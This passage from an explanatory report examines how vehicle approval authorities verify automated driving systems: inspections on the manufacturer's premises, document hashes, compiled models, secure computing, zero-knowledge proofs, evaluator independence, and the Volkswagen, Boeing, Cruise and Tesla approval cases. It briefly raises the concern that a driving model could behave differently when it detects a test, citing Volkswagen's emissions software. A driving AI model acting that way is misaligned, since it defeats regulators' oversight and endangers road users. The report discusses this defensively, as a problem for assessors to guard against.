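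Ratings can also reveal more than a company expects. If the list contains cut-ins at every gap from 5 to 40 metres, the assessor can see where the ratings change from "fail" to "acceptable" and so learn the shortest gap the system can handle acceptably. This is useful to the assessor, but a competitor could learn it too if the authority published the full list with its ratings.

### Reading documents on the manufacturer's premises

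Ratings give the assessor no access to the company's reasoning. Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, offers a different compromise. Under the rules published by UNECE, the manufacturer divides its documentation into three parts:

- A brief information document becomes part of the approval.
- A formal package explains the system's functions, components and safety concept. The authority receives it and must keep it available for at least 10 years after production of the vehicle type ends.
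- Confidential analyses stay with the manufacturer. It must open them for inspection during the assessment, for example at its engineering site, and keep them available for the same 10 years.

The confidential part contains the plans and results of the manufacturer's validation tests and the hazard analysis, which works from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards. The assessor selects some hazards and checks whether the manufacturer's argument about them is logical and whether the system does what the argument describes.

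Some requirements are hard to assess without access to the design. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, uses the words "shall be designed to" for requirements that are easier to verify from the design than from performance. For example, a system that starts a manoeuvre by itself must be designed to follow national traffic rules. A test drive can show that the system obeyed the rules that came up on one route, but an assessor has to look at the design to learn how it handles the others.

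Reading the documents also helps the assessor choose better tests. Regulation No. 157 requires the authority to check how the system reacts when a unit fails, by sending it signals that imitate the failure. The authority must do this for at least one unit, but may not test several failures at once. If a vehicle has 40 units and a failure in one of them would be dangerous, testing one unit at random would find the problem one time in 40. An assessor who has read that the main and backup computers share a power supply will test the power supply. Targeted checks find more faults than random ones, but if they find nothing, the assessor can't use the spot-check formula to estimate how many errors remain.

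An inspection on the company's premises has practical disadvantages. At three minutes a page, a 600-page safety case takes 30 hours to read, and the inspector may have only two days. A statistician back at the office can't look at a suspicious result. The authority should agree on the conditions with the company before the visit, including which specialists may attend, whether they can search the files electronically, what notes they may take away, and whether they can come back.

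If a supplier built the automated driving system (ADS), the carmaker may not have the documents. Regulation No. 157 requires carmakers to make arrangements with suppliers about safety management, but an inspector may still have to visit both companies to follow one argument. The United Kingdom's concern about suppliers withholding information would also apply here.

### What an authority can prove without a copy

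Regulation No. 157 requires assessors to write traceable reports, for example by recording the version codes of the documents they inspected. The model assessment form has spaces for the formal package's reference number, date of issue and latest update.

Suppose an authority inspects the robotaxi company's analyses under the same rules, and four years later one of the vehicles hits a cyclist. The authority can prove that its inspector saw version 3.2 of the hazard analysis. It also has the inspector's conclusions, the measurements from its own tests and a copy of the formal package.

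It can't prove what version 3.2 contained about cyclists. The company might produce a document labelled 3.2 that includes a page on cyclists in low sun, a page the inspector doesn't remember reading. The company may have added it after the crash, or the inspector may have missed it. Even an honest company would have trouble proving that the page had always been there.

The records could also disappear. A company that goes bankrupt may not keep its files for 10 years after production ends, and some of its last vehicles may still be on the road after those 10 years. The rule also doesn't specify who may read the confidential material after the assessment.

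An inspector could ask to copy the few pages the decision depends on. The company could also leave a sealed copy of everything with a notary or another trusted third party, who would release it to the authority after a serious crash. That would preserve the record if the company went bankrupt or later changed its own copy, but the third party would then have to guard all of the company's secrets.

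### Hashes that identify a file

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, lets the authority recognise a document later without keeping a copy. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code whether the file is a one-page memo or a model with billions of weights. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same code.

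If the inspector had calculated the hash of version 3.2 during the visit, the dispute about the missing page would take minutes to settle. The company would produce its document, and the authority would calculate the hash again. Matching hashes would prove that the document was the same one, but not that its contents were true or that the inspector had read them. The authority can't recover a lost document from its hash, so the company still has to keep the original.

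Hashes can also identify the software that an assessor tested, and they are stricter than the manufacturer-defined identification numbers in the European Commission's rules and Regulation No. 157. Regulation No. 157 requires the vehicle to record certain events, such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, with the software version at the time clearly identifiable. But the manufacturer has to change a unit's software identification only when an update alters the unit's function in a way relevant to the Regulation, so the authority relies on the manufacturer to recognise such an update.

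A hash changes with every update, however trivial. This prevents undisclosed changes, but the authority still has to find out which ones matter. It also has to know that the file it hashed is the one running in the vehicle. A vehicle can check its own software when it starts, but the authority then has to trust the part of the vehicle that does the checking.

Manufacturers already use hashes in production vehicles. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires them to keep a register of approved software versions with data for detecting changes, which may include hash values. Hashing the documents that inspectors read would need little new technology.

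Hashes could also strengthen the TNO procedure. Before the assessor chooses its spot checks, the company would hash the detailed log of each of its 1,000 tests. It would then combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one code remained, which it would give to the assessor. After the draw, the company would hand over the logs of the 59 selected tests, each with about 10 intermediate hashes. The assessor could then confirm that the company had fixed those logs in advance, without seeing the other 941.

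The company would have to add a long random number to each log before hashing it. Otherwise, an assessor could guess the contents of a short or predictable file, hash the guess and see whether the codes matched. A file that contained only one of the four ratings would take at most four guesses.

Authorities could share document hashes through DETA, their database for approval documents. A foreign authority that later inspected the same analysis could use the hash to confirm that the version had not changed. The group that runs DETA has invited suggestions for new uses, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

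### Simulation models that the assessor can run but not read

The TNO procedure rules out simulation by the assessor because companies won't share a model of the vehicle. A compiled model may overcome that objection, because compiling translates readable source code into machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can understand only with great effort. The company could give the assessor a compiled version of its driving software, along with models of the sensors and brakes. The assessor would then run its own scenarios, including ones it couldn't stage on a track.

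Carmakers and suppliers already exchange compiled models during development, and a common format for these models, the Functional Mock-up Interface, has existed since 2010. A supplier can use it to send a carmaker a working gearbox model without revealing how the gearbox's control software works. An authority could use the same technology to assess an ADS, although a complete driving system is much larger than a gearbox model and harder to connect to another simulator.

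An assessor that runs a compiled model itself knows that no bad runs were left out. It still has to assume that the model behaves like the vehicle, and it needs the usual credibility assessment and some comparison runs on a track to support that assumption. It also has to assume that the software doesn't behave differently during a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An assessor that can't read the code would struggle to find similar software in a driving model. Random track tests that closely resemble ordinary driving would offer some protection.

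Compilation protects an AI model only weakly, because the weights are stored as numbers and an expert may be able to extract them from the file. The company can encrypt the file, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls that computer may then be able to copy them from its memory. A company that trusts the laboratory might accept this risk for a braking model, but probably not for a driving model that cost hundreds of millions of euros to train.

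### Secure computing environments

The company and the assessor can reduce that risk by running the model on a computer that neither of them fully controls. The simplest version is an offline computer in a locked room. The company installs its model and the assessor brings its scenarios. Both sides watch the test, then erase the computer. Only the results they agreed on in advance leave the room.

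Some processors can do much the same without the room. They run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor then signs a statement that includes the hash of the program it loaded. For the robotaxi, the process could work like this:

1. The company and the assessor agree on a test program and on the results it may release.
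2. The processor loads the program and signs a statement with its hash.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash, and send their encrypted files to the protected area. The company sends its driving model and the assessor sends its scenarios.
4. The program runs the scenarios, releases the ratings and the hash of the driving model, and deletes the files.

This arrangement also keeps the scenarios secret from the company, which a test on the company's own simulator can't do.

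The signed statement is evidence that a particular program ran on a genuine processor. Because the program reports the hash of the driving model, the assessor also knows which model produced the ratings. The company and the assessor both have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from processors of this kind. Both also have to trust the test program, which might contain an error that makes every result look good. Both should therefore be able to read its source code, which needn't contain any secrets about the vehicle.

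Cloud companies already rent out such processors, including graphics processors that can run large AI models. Vehicles contain smaller secure chips that protect encryption keys. Neither the TNO procedure nor the inspection rules in Regulation No. 157 cover testing a driving model in a secure environment, so an authority would have to agree on arrangements with each company.

The best first use might be to replay near misses from end-to-end systems, whose weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. An authority could try this in a locked room before investing in special hardware. The company would probably want to limit the number of runs, because someone who can query a model without limit can train another model to imitate it.

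### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to prove to Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. Ben is therefore convinced that the colours differ, but he doesn't learn which ball is red.

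The same principle works for computer programs, though the mathematics is much more complicated. The robotaxi company would first give the authority a hash of its driving model. The authority would then send a set of camera images, and the company would return the model's decision, such as to brake, with a proof that the model with that hash made that decision from those images. The authority could check the proof without seeing the model's weights. With some kinds of proof, authorities in other countries could check it too.

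A proof covers only the exact statement the company made. It can show that a model brakes for a given set of images, but not that the images are realistic, that the same model is installed in the vehicle, or that the cameras would work on a cold morning. A requirement such as "free from unreasonable risk" is too vague to prove mathematically, so somebody would still have to translate it into specific tests and argue that those tests were sufficient.

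Producing the proofs is also slow. Suppose a scenario lasts 20 seconds and the system makes 10 decisions a second. If proving each decision takes 10 minutes, the company needs about 33 hours to prove the results of a single run. It could use many computers at once, but 1,000 runs would still take more than 33,000 hours of computing.

Some digital currencies use zero-knowledge proofs every day. Researchers have also produced them for image classifiers and large language models, but this takes much more computation than running the model normally. For a complete driving system, such a proof would still be experimental. An authority could learn most of the same things sooner in a secure computing environment, if it were willing to trust the processor.

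### What each procedure reveals

| Procedure | What it reveals, and to whom | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| TNO ratings and spot checks | The assessor sees the test list, one rating per test and the results of its own repeats. After approval, the company uploads detailed driving data | Results that nobody repeated, margins within a rating, and situations missing from the list |
| Inspection on the manufacturer's premises | The visiting inspectors see hazard analyses and validation results | Pages that the inspectors didn't read and, without a copy or a hash, what the documents said at the time |
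| Hashes | Anyone who receives the hash can recognise the file but can't read it | Whether the document is true, the software is safe, or the vehicle runs the same file |
| Compiled or encrypted model | The assessor sees how the model responds to any scenario, and might extract the weights if the protection fails | Whether the model matches the vehicle and behaves the same way outside tests |
| Secure computing environment | The assessor sees only the agreed results, and the company doesn't see the scenarios | Whether the processor is secure, the simulator is accurate, and the vehicle runs the same model |
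| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone who checks the proof learns that one exact statement is true | Whether the inputs are realistic, the sensors work, and the vehicle runs the same model |

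## When authorities rely on paid testers, manufacturers and one another

Few of the people who depend on a robotaxi's approval can check it themselves. Passengers rely on the authority, the authority may rely on a technical service, and authorities abroad rely on both. All of them need to know whether the evaluator would have refused the vehicle if the evidence had warranted it.

### Three questions about independence

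An evaluator is independent if the interests of the company it judges can't sway its verdict. Few evaluators are completely independent. How close one comes depends on who pays it, who chooses the evidence, and who bears the consequences if the approval is wrong.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the evidence | Who bears the cost of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical service | Usually the manufacturer | The rules for a brake, but largely the manufacturer for an ADS | Mostly road users, though the laboratory could lose its appointment |
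| Manufacturer's own laboratory | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, within the rules | Road users, then the manufacturer through recalls and lawsuits |
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer, by setting the scope | Mostly road users, though the auditor's reputation may suffer |
| Approval authority | Applicants, taxpayers or both | The authority, from what the manufacturer discloses | Road users in every country that accepts the approval |
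| Insurers' research institute | Insurers | The institute, mostly from crash and mileage records | Road users, and insurers through claims |

The European Union requires technical services, the laboratories that assess vehicles, to be free from all pressures, "particularly financial", that might influence their results. They may not design, make, supply or maintain the vehicles they assess, and they must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. But a manufacturer can still be a laboratory's customer. If one manufacturer provides a fifth of a laboratory's income, rejecting its robotaxi could lead to layoffs at the laboratory within a year, while a lenient verdict might have no consequences until much later.

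Laboratories can reply that their business depends on their reputation. This is a good argument when they test brakes, because anyone can repeat the test and expose a false result. It is weaker when they assess a safety case, because a hazard the case omits may not cause a crash for millions of miles.

A manufacturer can sometimes be its own technical service. The 1958 Agreement allows this only for Regulations that provide for it, and only for tests in the manufacturer's own facilities. EU law also requires the laboratory to be a separate part of the company, hold accreditation and take no part in the design work. These conditions are reasonable for a test with a fixed limit, but they would offer much less protection if the laboratory had to decide whether its own company's safety argument was convincing.

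Developers also commission audits that no regulator requires. Waymo, for example, has hired the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit parts of its safety work, including its remote assistance. An outside auditor can notice problems that staff have stopped seeing and read documents that the company would not publish. But the company chooses what is audited, and an audit of remote assistance reveals little about whether the cameras detect cyclists.

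The company may also choose which audits to announce. Suppose a badly run safety programme has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one audit. If its developer hires three auditors who work independently, it has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one favourable report, and it can publish only that. Nothing suggests that Waymo has done this, but readers of a single favourable report can't rule it out for any company. A developer could solve the problem by announcing each audit before it starts and giving regulators the full report whatever the result.

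### Diesel cars that recognised the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software in its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cheat on them. On the road, some of those cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Volkswagen knew exactly what the evidence would be, even though it didn't choose it. Every car followed the same speed profile in a laboratory, so engineers could write software to recognise the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, and Volkswagen neither paid them nor knew their route in advance.

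A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2017 that national authorities had failed to look for such software, although EU law banned it and researchers had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The inquiry also criticised competition for manufacturers' business. A carmaker could choose among national authorities and the laboratories they had appointed, so a strict authority risked losing applicants without keeping dirty cars off its roads.

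A dispute over Fiat cars showed how little an authority could do about another country's approval. In 2016, Germany's authority reported that the emissions controls on some models largely switched off after about 22 minutes. The official test lasted about 20 minutes. Italy, which had approved the cars, maintained that they complied. Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval, so it asked the European Commission to mediate. In May 2017, the Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy.

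The United States imposed the largest penalties. Volkswagen pleaded guilty there in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of far larger sums to buy back cars and compensate owners. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion the following year.

Europe added emissions tests on public roads and rewrote its type-approval law. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a late draft of that law, acknowledges that an official review in 2013, two years before the scandal, had called for stronger guarantees of independence. Under the final law, the Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, and each country must check a minimum number of cars already on the market.

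The Commission had proposed to stop technical services from collecting fees directly from manufacturers, but governments left that ban out of the final law. The reforms therefore made it more likely that somebody would catch a false result, while leaving in place much of the incentive to produce one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

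The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf. According to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. Delegation is common in aviation because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft far better than a regulator can, and it had worked well enough for decades.

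Delegation failed on MCAS partly because the FAA no longer knew enough to decide what it could safely delegate. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about how the system worked to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees acting for the regulator. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that there had been "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

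Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. It agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty, with most of the money going to airlines as compensation. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaching that agreement, then reached a new one with the company, and a judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025.

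A US law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Europe's aviation regulator, which had relied heavily on the FAA's work, did its own review before allowing the 737 MAX back into service.

An approval authority for robotaxis could make the FAA's mistake without formally delegating anything. If the manufacturer writes the safety case, runs the simulations and explains what they mean, the authority's approval may add little. The authority needs to assess the new parts of the design itself, and it needs staff who can recognise them. As the MCAS change shows, it should also compare the final design with the one it first assessed, since the version its experts understood may no longer be the version on sale.

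### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the robotaxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Its written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

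Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted it in several meetings, and nobody told the regulators what they had missed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

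Cruise commissioned and paid for the report, and controlled access to its staff and messages. The report still damaged the company, which suggests that payment alone doesn't determine an investigator's findings. But several agencies were already investigating and could compare the report with their own evidence. A favourable report that later proved false would have made matters worse for Cruise, which isn't normally true of an audit commissioned when no agency is investigating.

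California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. NHTSA also required Cruise to submit a plan for better crash reporting and to provide more information about its fleet, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

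Volkswagen prepared its cars for a known test, and Boeing's regulator understood too little about its aircraft. Cruise's regulators could have understood the dragging at once, but they depended on the company to show it to them. After a serious crash, an authority should therefore ask for the original recording, from a minute before the impact until the vehicle is switched off, and watch it on its own equipment.

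### One approval for many countries

Authorities also depend on one another. Under Article 3 of the 1958 Agreement, countries that apply a UN Regulation must accept each other's approvals for vehicles entering their markets, without "any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Carmakers therefore do not have to repeat the same brake test in dozens of countries, and consumers lose nothing if every laboratory would have measured the same 70-metre stopping distance.

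A verdict on a safety case depends more on who reaches it. At a January 2026 meeting on the draft of Regulation No. 185, Switzerland asked whether paragraph 17, on authorities' competence, would also apply to "receiving" authorities, which accept an approval from abroad. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom's representative said it would apply only to "granting" authorities.

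The British reading makes sense, because a receiving authority doesn't decide whether to approve the vehicle. If every receiving country had to employ machine-learning specialists and statisticians, small countries could not join the system, and manufacturers would lose much of the benefit of a single approval. But under this reading, a robotaxi may legally enter a country where nobody in the authority can judge the argument for its safety.

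It also separates the cost of an assessment from much of its benefit. Suppose another 40 weeks of specialist work, at the earlier assumed rate of €4,000 a week, would prevent crashes with an expected cost of €1 million. The work would be worthwhile, since it costs €160,000. But if the robotaxis drive in equal numbers in ten countries, the country whose authority does the work gets only €100,000 of the benefit, so a government that considered only its own residents would skip the work.

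### What a small country can do

A country of 600,000 people might have an approval authority with three engineers, none of whom has worked on automated driving. If a larger country approves a robotaxi under Regulation No. 185, the manufacturer may want to sell it in the small country too.

If the small country applies the Regulation, it can't demand its own track test before accepting an approval. Its best chance to avoid that obligation is to opt out before the Regulation enters into force. It can join later, and the Regulation would bind it 60 days after it gives notice. To leave, it has to give a year's notice and keep accepting approvals during that year.

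A country with no experts can therefore reasonably wait. But waiting delays a useful technology, and under Article 5 only countries that apply a Regulation have the right to request the file behind an approval.

That right is broad, because the approval file has to contain:

- the manufacturer's description of the vehicle type and the technical service's test report, with measured values
- the authority's choice of the worst-case version, and the reasons for it
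- a record of any significant interpretation of the rules, different test method or new technology
- a statement on the arrangements for building every vehicle to the approved design
- the certificate

UNECE's *Resolving Interpretation Issues and Requirements for the Technical Services* (2007) gives an authority 14 working days to send these documents or explain the delay. If it is late, it must say when they will arrive, within a further 28 days. Under the same guidance, authorities in a dispute over interpretation should share commercially sensitive material only if it helps the decision, and should agree with the manufacturer beforehand on who will receive it.

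For a robotaxi, the most useful evidence may not be in the file. If the granting authority read the hazard analysis at the manufacturer's premises and didn't keep a copy, it can't send one. The small country could ask the manufacturer for its own visit, but it has no clear right to one under the treaty before it accepts the vehicle.

The three engineers would also struggle to use a complete file. They should probably start with the record of significant interpretations, because it should show what the granting authority took "a competent and careful driver" to mean. They could then compare the robotaxi's ODD with local roads. They wouldn't need to know any machine learning to notice an important gap in the tests, such as the absence of trams and steep, icy streets when the country has both.

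The treaty covers the vehicle's entry into the market, not taxi licences or traffic law. A small country can therefore admit the robotaxi and, if national law allows, limit a taxi service to 20 vehicles in one district for its first winter. Such a limit may protect residents better than having three people review a file that took eight specialists 20 weeks.

### How to challenge an approval

Article 4 requires a country to tell the granting authority if it finds that vehicles don't conform to the approved type or to the Regulation. If the vehicles fail a technical requirement, the granting authority must inform the other countries and get the problem fixed. Countries may ban the sale and use of the vehicles until it is fixed. If it isn't fixed within three months, the granting authority must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. It can extend the deadline by up to three months unless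 another country that applies the Regulation objects.

These powers are strong when everyone agrees that a vehicle is defective. For example, a car that needs 80 metres to stop from 100 km/h clearly breaks the brake rules. But if a robotaxi passes a school at 40 km/h without slowing down, the granting authority may reply that its driving meets the standard.

The two authorities then have to review their procedures and try to agree. If they can't, they take the question to the UN working party responsible for the Regulation, which tries to reach a unanimous decision and can propose that the World Forum amend the Regulation. The treaty provides for binding arbitration of disputes over the treaty itself, but disputes over individual Regulations go through this slower process.

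Authorities can avoid some disputes by consulting each other before approval. An authority that has to make a significant interpretation of aRegulation must notify the others of its proposed solution, include any supporting information from the manufacturer, and give them 14 days to reply. Ordinary brakes rarely raise such questions, but the first robotaxi applications will probably raise several each, so other countries could learn a lot from these notices. However, 14 days is little time for a small authority that must first find someone who understands the question.

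### Peer evaluation in the EU

EU authorities also inspect one another's work. At least once every five years, a team from two other countries' authorities examines how each authority assesses and monitors its technical services, including their staff's competence and whether their test methods and results are correct. The team also visits a technical service of its choice. The Commission may take part, and it publishes a summary of the results.

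This can catch a careless laboratory, but the evaluation covers how the authority oversees its laboratories, not whether a particular robotaxi should have passed. The five-year gap between evaluations is also long. RDW in the Netherlands issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, so an authority of its size would issue around 250,000 in that time.

Many authorities may also be exempt from the system. An authority is exempt if it appoints all its technical services on the basis of accreditation, meaning that a national accreditation body has already checked them. The exemption avoids inspecting the same technical service twice, but an accredited service can still be reluctant to fail its largest customer.

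EU law adds another check when an authority assesses a technical service itself. The authority must invite representatives of the Commission and of at least two other countries' authorities to join the assessment. Afterwards, all other EU authorities have a month to read the report, ask questions and request more evidence. Sceptical outsiders can therefore intervene before the technical service starts work, which is much easier than challenging its findings later.

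The Commission separately reviews how the authorities carry out approvals, but the 2017 draft describes the Commission's recommendations as non-binding. None of these checks requires an authority to judge a safety case with known flaws. Two foreign colleagues could run that exercise during a peer evaluation, and it would reveal more about robotaxi approvals than reviewing the laboratory's paperwork again.

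### One authority for every certificate

Besides approving a vehicle, authorities certify its manufacturer's management systems for cybersecurity under Regulation No. 155 and for software updates under Regulation No. 156. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) summarises a proposal from May 2026 that would require an authority to refuse type approval if a different authority had issued the relevant management-system certificate.

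The proposal is meant to let one authority assess everything together and to make clear where a manufacturer has to report problems. Splitting responsibility between authorities can leave gaps. Authority A might certify the company's process for updates, assuming that B will test each important one, while B approves the robotaxi, assuming that A's audit makes those tests unnecessary. If an update then caused problems, both could say they had done their part.

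A single authority would have all the information, but there would be no second authority to notice what it missed. A manufacturer with a certificate from one country would also have to repeat the audit to get a vehicle approval from another. Having to repeat the audit might discourage the manufacturer from switching to a more lenient authority, but it could also discourage it from leaving a lenient one it had already chosen.

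The working party on automated vehicles has since adopted amendments about which authority issues these certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A single accountable authority seems better for updates, because someone has to be able to stop a dangerous release quickly. A second authority could still review the file without sharing responsibility for the certificate.

### Approving the driving system separately

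Britain has proposed considering whether to approve an ADS as a separate technical unit. Separate approval would divide the work in another way, since each carmaker would still need approval for the finished vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency point out that regulators already approve lighting, tyres, glazing and fuel systems this way, and they list independent audits of the supplier as one benefit.

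Letting suppliers apply for approval themselves could have a substantial benefit. When a carmaker submits a system it bought, it may not know the answers to an assessor's questions, and the supplier may not want the carmaker to hear those answers. A supplier that applied itself could show its design to the authority without revealing it to the carmaker.

But an ADS depends on the vehicle around it more than a headlamp does. Suppose the supplier's safety case assumes a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows at 7 metres per second squared, so that it stops from 50 km/h in 16.6 metres. A carmaker then installs the system in a heavier van that slows at only 6 metres per second squared and needs 18.9 metres to stop. If the software starts braking when a pedestrian is 17 metres away, the van might hit the pedestrian. The supplier could still say that its system worked as designed, and the carmaker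 could say that the van's brakes had passed their test.

The British paper says that some requirements are difficult to split, and suggests shared requirements for safety management and validation in actual vehicles. A separate approval should list the conditions it depends on, such as minimum braking performance and exact camera positions. The authority that approves the finished vehicle would have to check each condition. That authority would also need enough of the supplier's file to understand why the conditions mattered if a different authority had approved the ADS.

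### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The dispute over Tesla's supervised driving system shows how European authorities behave when they don't have to accept another authority's approval. RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment. According to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exception for new technology, because parts of the system didn't fit existing rules. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries could recognise it or wait for a vote in the committee where national governments decide on such exemptions.

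RDW does fairly well on two of the three questions about independence. It ran its own tests and checked Tesla's data. It also required Tesla to submit its mandatory reports monthly instead of yearly, so it can correct a mistake sooner. The third question is about payment, and RDW's applicants pay it fees, as is usual. An error would put road users at risk wherever governments accepted the system.

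The European Transport Safety Council objected early to giving one authority so much influence. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned in April that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could admit the system based on a single national approval. The committee's members do represent governments, but outsiders can't see the evidence they discuss.

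Traficom, the Finnish authority, reviewed the approval documents with RDW and Tesla and published its doubts in June. One was that drivers with their hands off the wheel need an extra moment to take over, possibly while the wheel is moving. Others concerned overtaking on winding roads and suddenly losing grip on slippery roads. Traficom viewed the system positively overall, and Finland later accepted it.

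Traficom also questioned a setting that let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 per cent, with a cap of 120 km/h on motorways. Tesla argued that drivers needed some flexibility when the system misread a sign, and that a car travelling exactly at the limit could disrupt traffic. But in a 50 km/h zone, the setting allowed 75 km/h. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, braking from 75 km/h takes 31 metres, compared with 13.8 metres from 50 km/h. With a 10 per cent margin, the car would be travelling at 55 km/h and need 16.7 metres.

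France and Sweden withheld their support over speeding. Germany had similar objections and also considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, according to Prior (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. In September, Tesla agreed to a 10 per cent speed margin. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved the change in early November. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. By then, Germany's transport minister was backing fast EU-wide approval, according to Stan (2026) in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*.

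The date of the vote kept changing. The committee's October agenda set aside only 25 minutes for further discussion, according to Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (2026). The Commission then postponed a vote planned for 1 December by two weeks. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on 15 December as possible but not certain. The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

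Meanwhile, Italy became the first large EU country to accept the system, on 20 November. Its transport minister cited a thorough technical assessment, according to C-Level Folha's *Itália permite carros autônomos da Tesla antes de aprovação na União Europeia* (2026). Twelve of the 27 member states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had then accepted it. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population.

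The 12 countries have only about 29 per cent of the EU's population, so three more small states would not be enough for Tesla to reach that threshold. If Germany, Spain and Poland also voted in favour, the total would be about 66 per cent. Without Germany, no three additional countries would be enough. A government that has accepted the system at home could still vote against it, although that seems unlikely.

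The 12 acceptances are weaker evidence of safety than 12 separate assessments would be. If most of those authorities relied on RDW's tests, an error in the tests would affect all of them. Finland's review is stronger evidence because Traficom asked its own questions about Finnish roads.

The objections seem to have improved the system. RDW had approved the 50 per cent margin, but Tesla reduced it while it still needed other governments' votes. Governments have no such vote on an ordinary approval under Regulation No. 185. If RDW approved a robotaxi under that Regulation, the other countries applying it would have to accept the vehicle. They might get 14 days to comment on a difficult interpretation before the approval, whereas discussion of Tesla's system has already lasted almost eight months.
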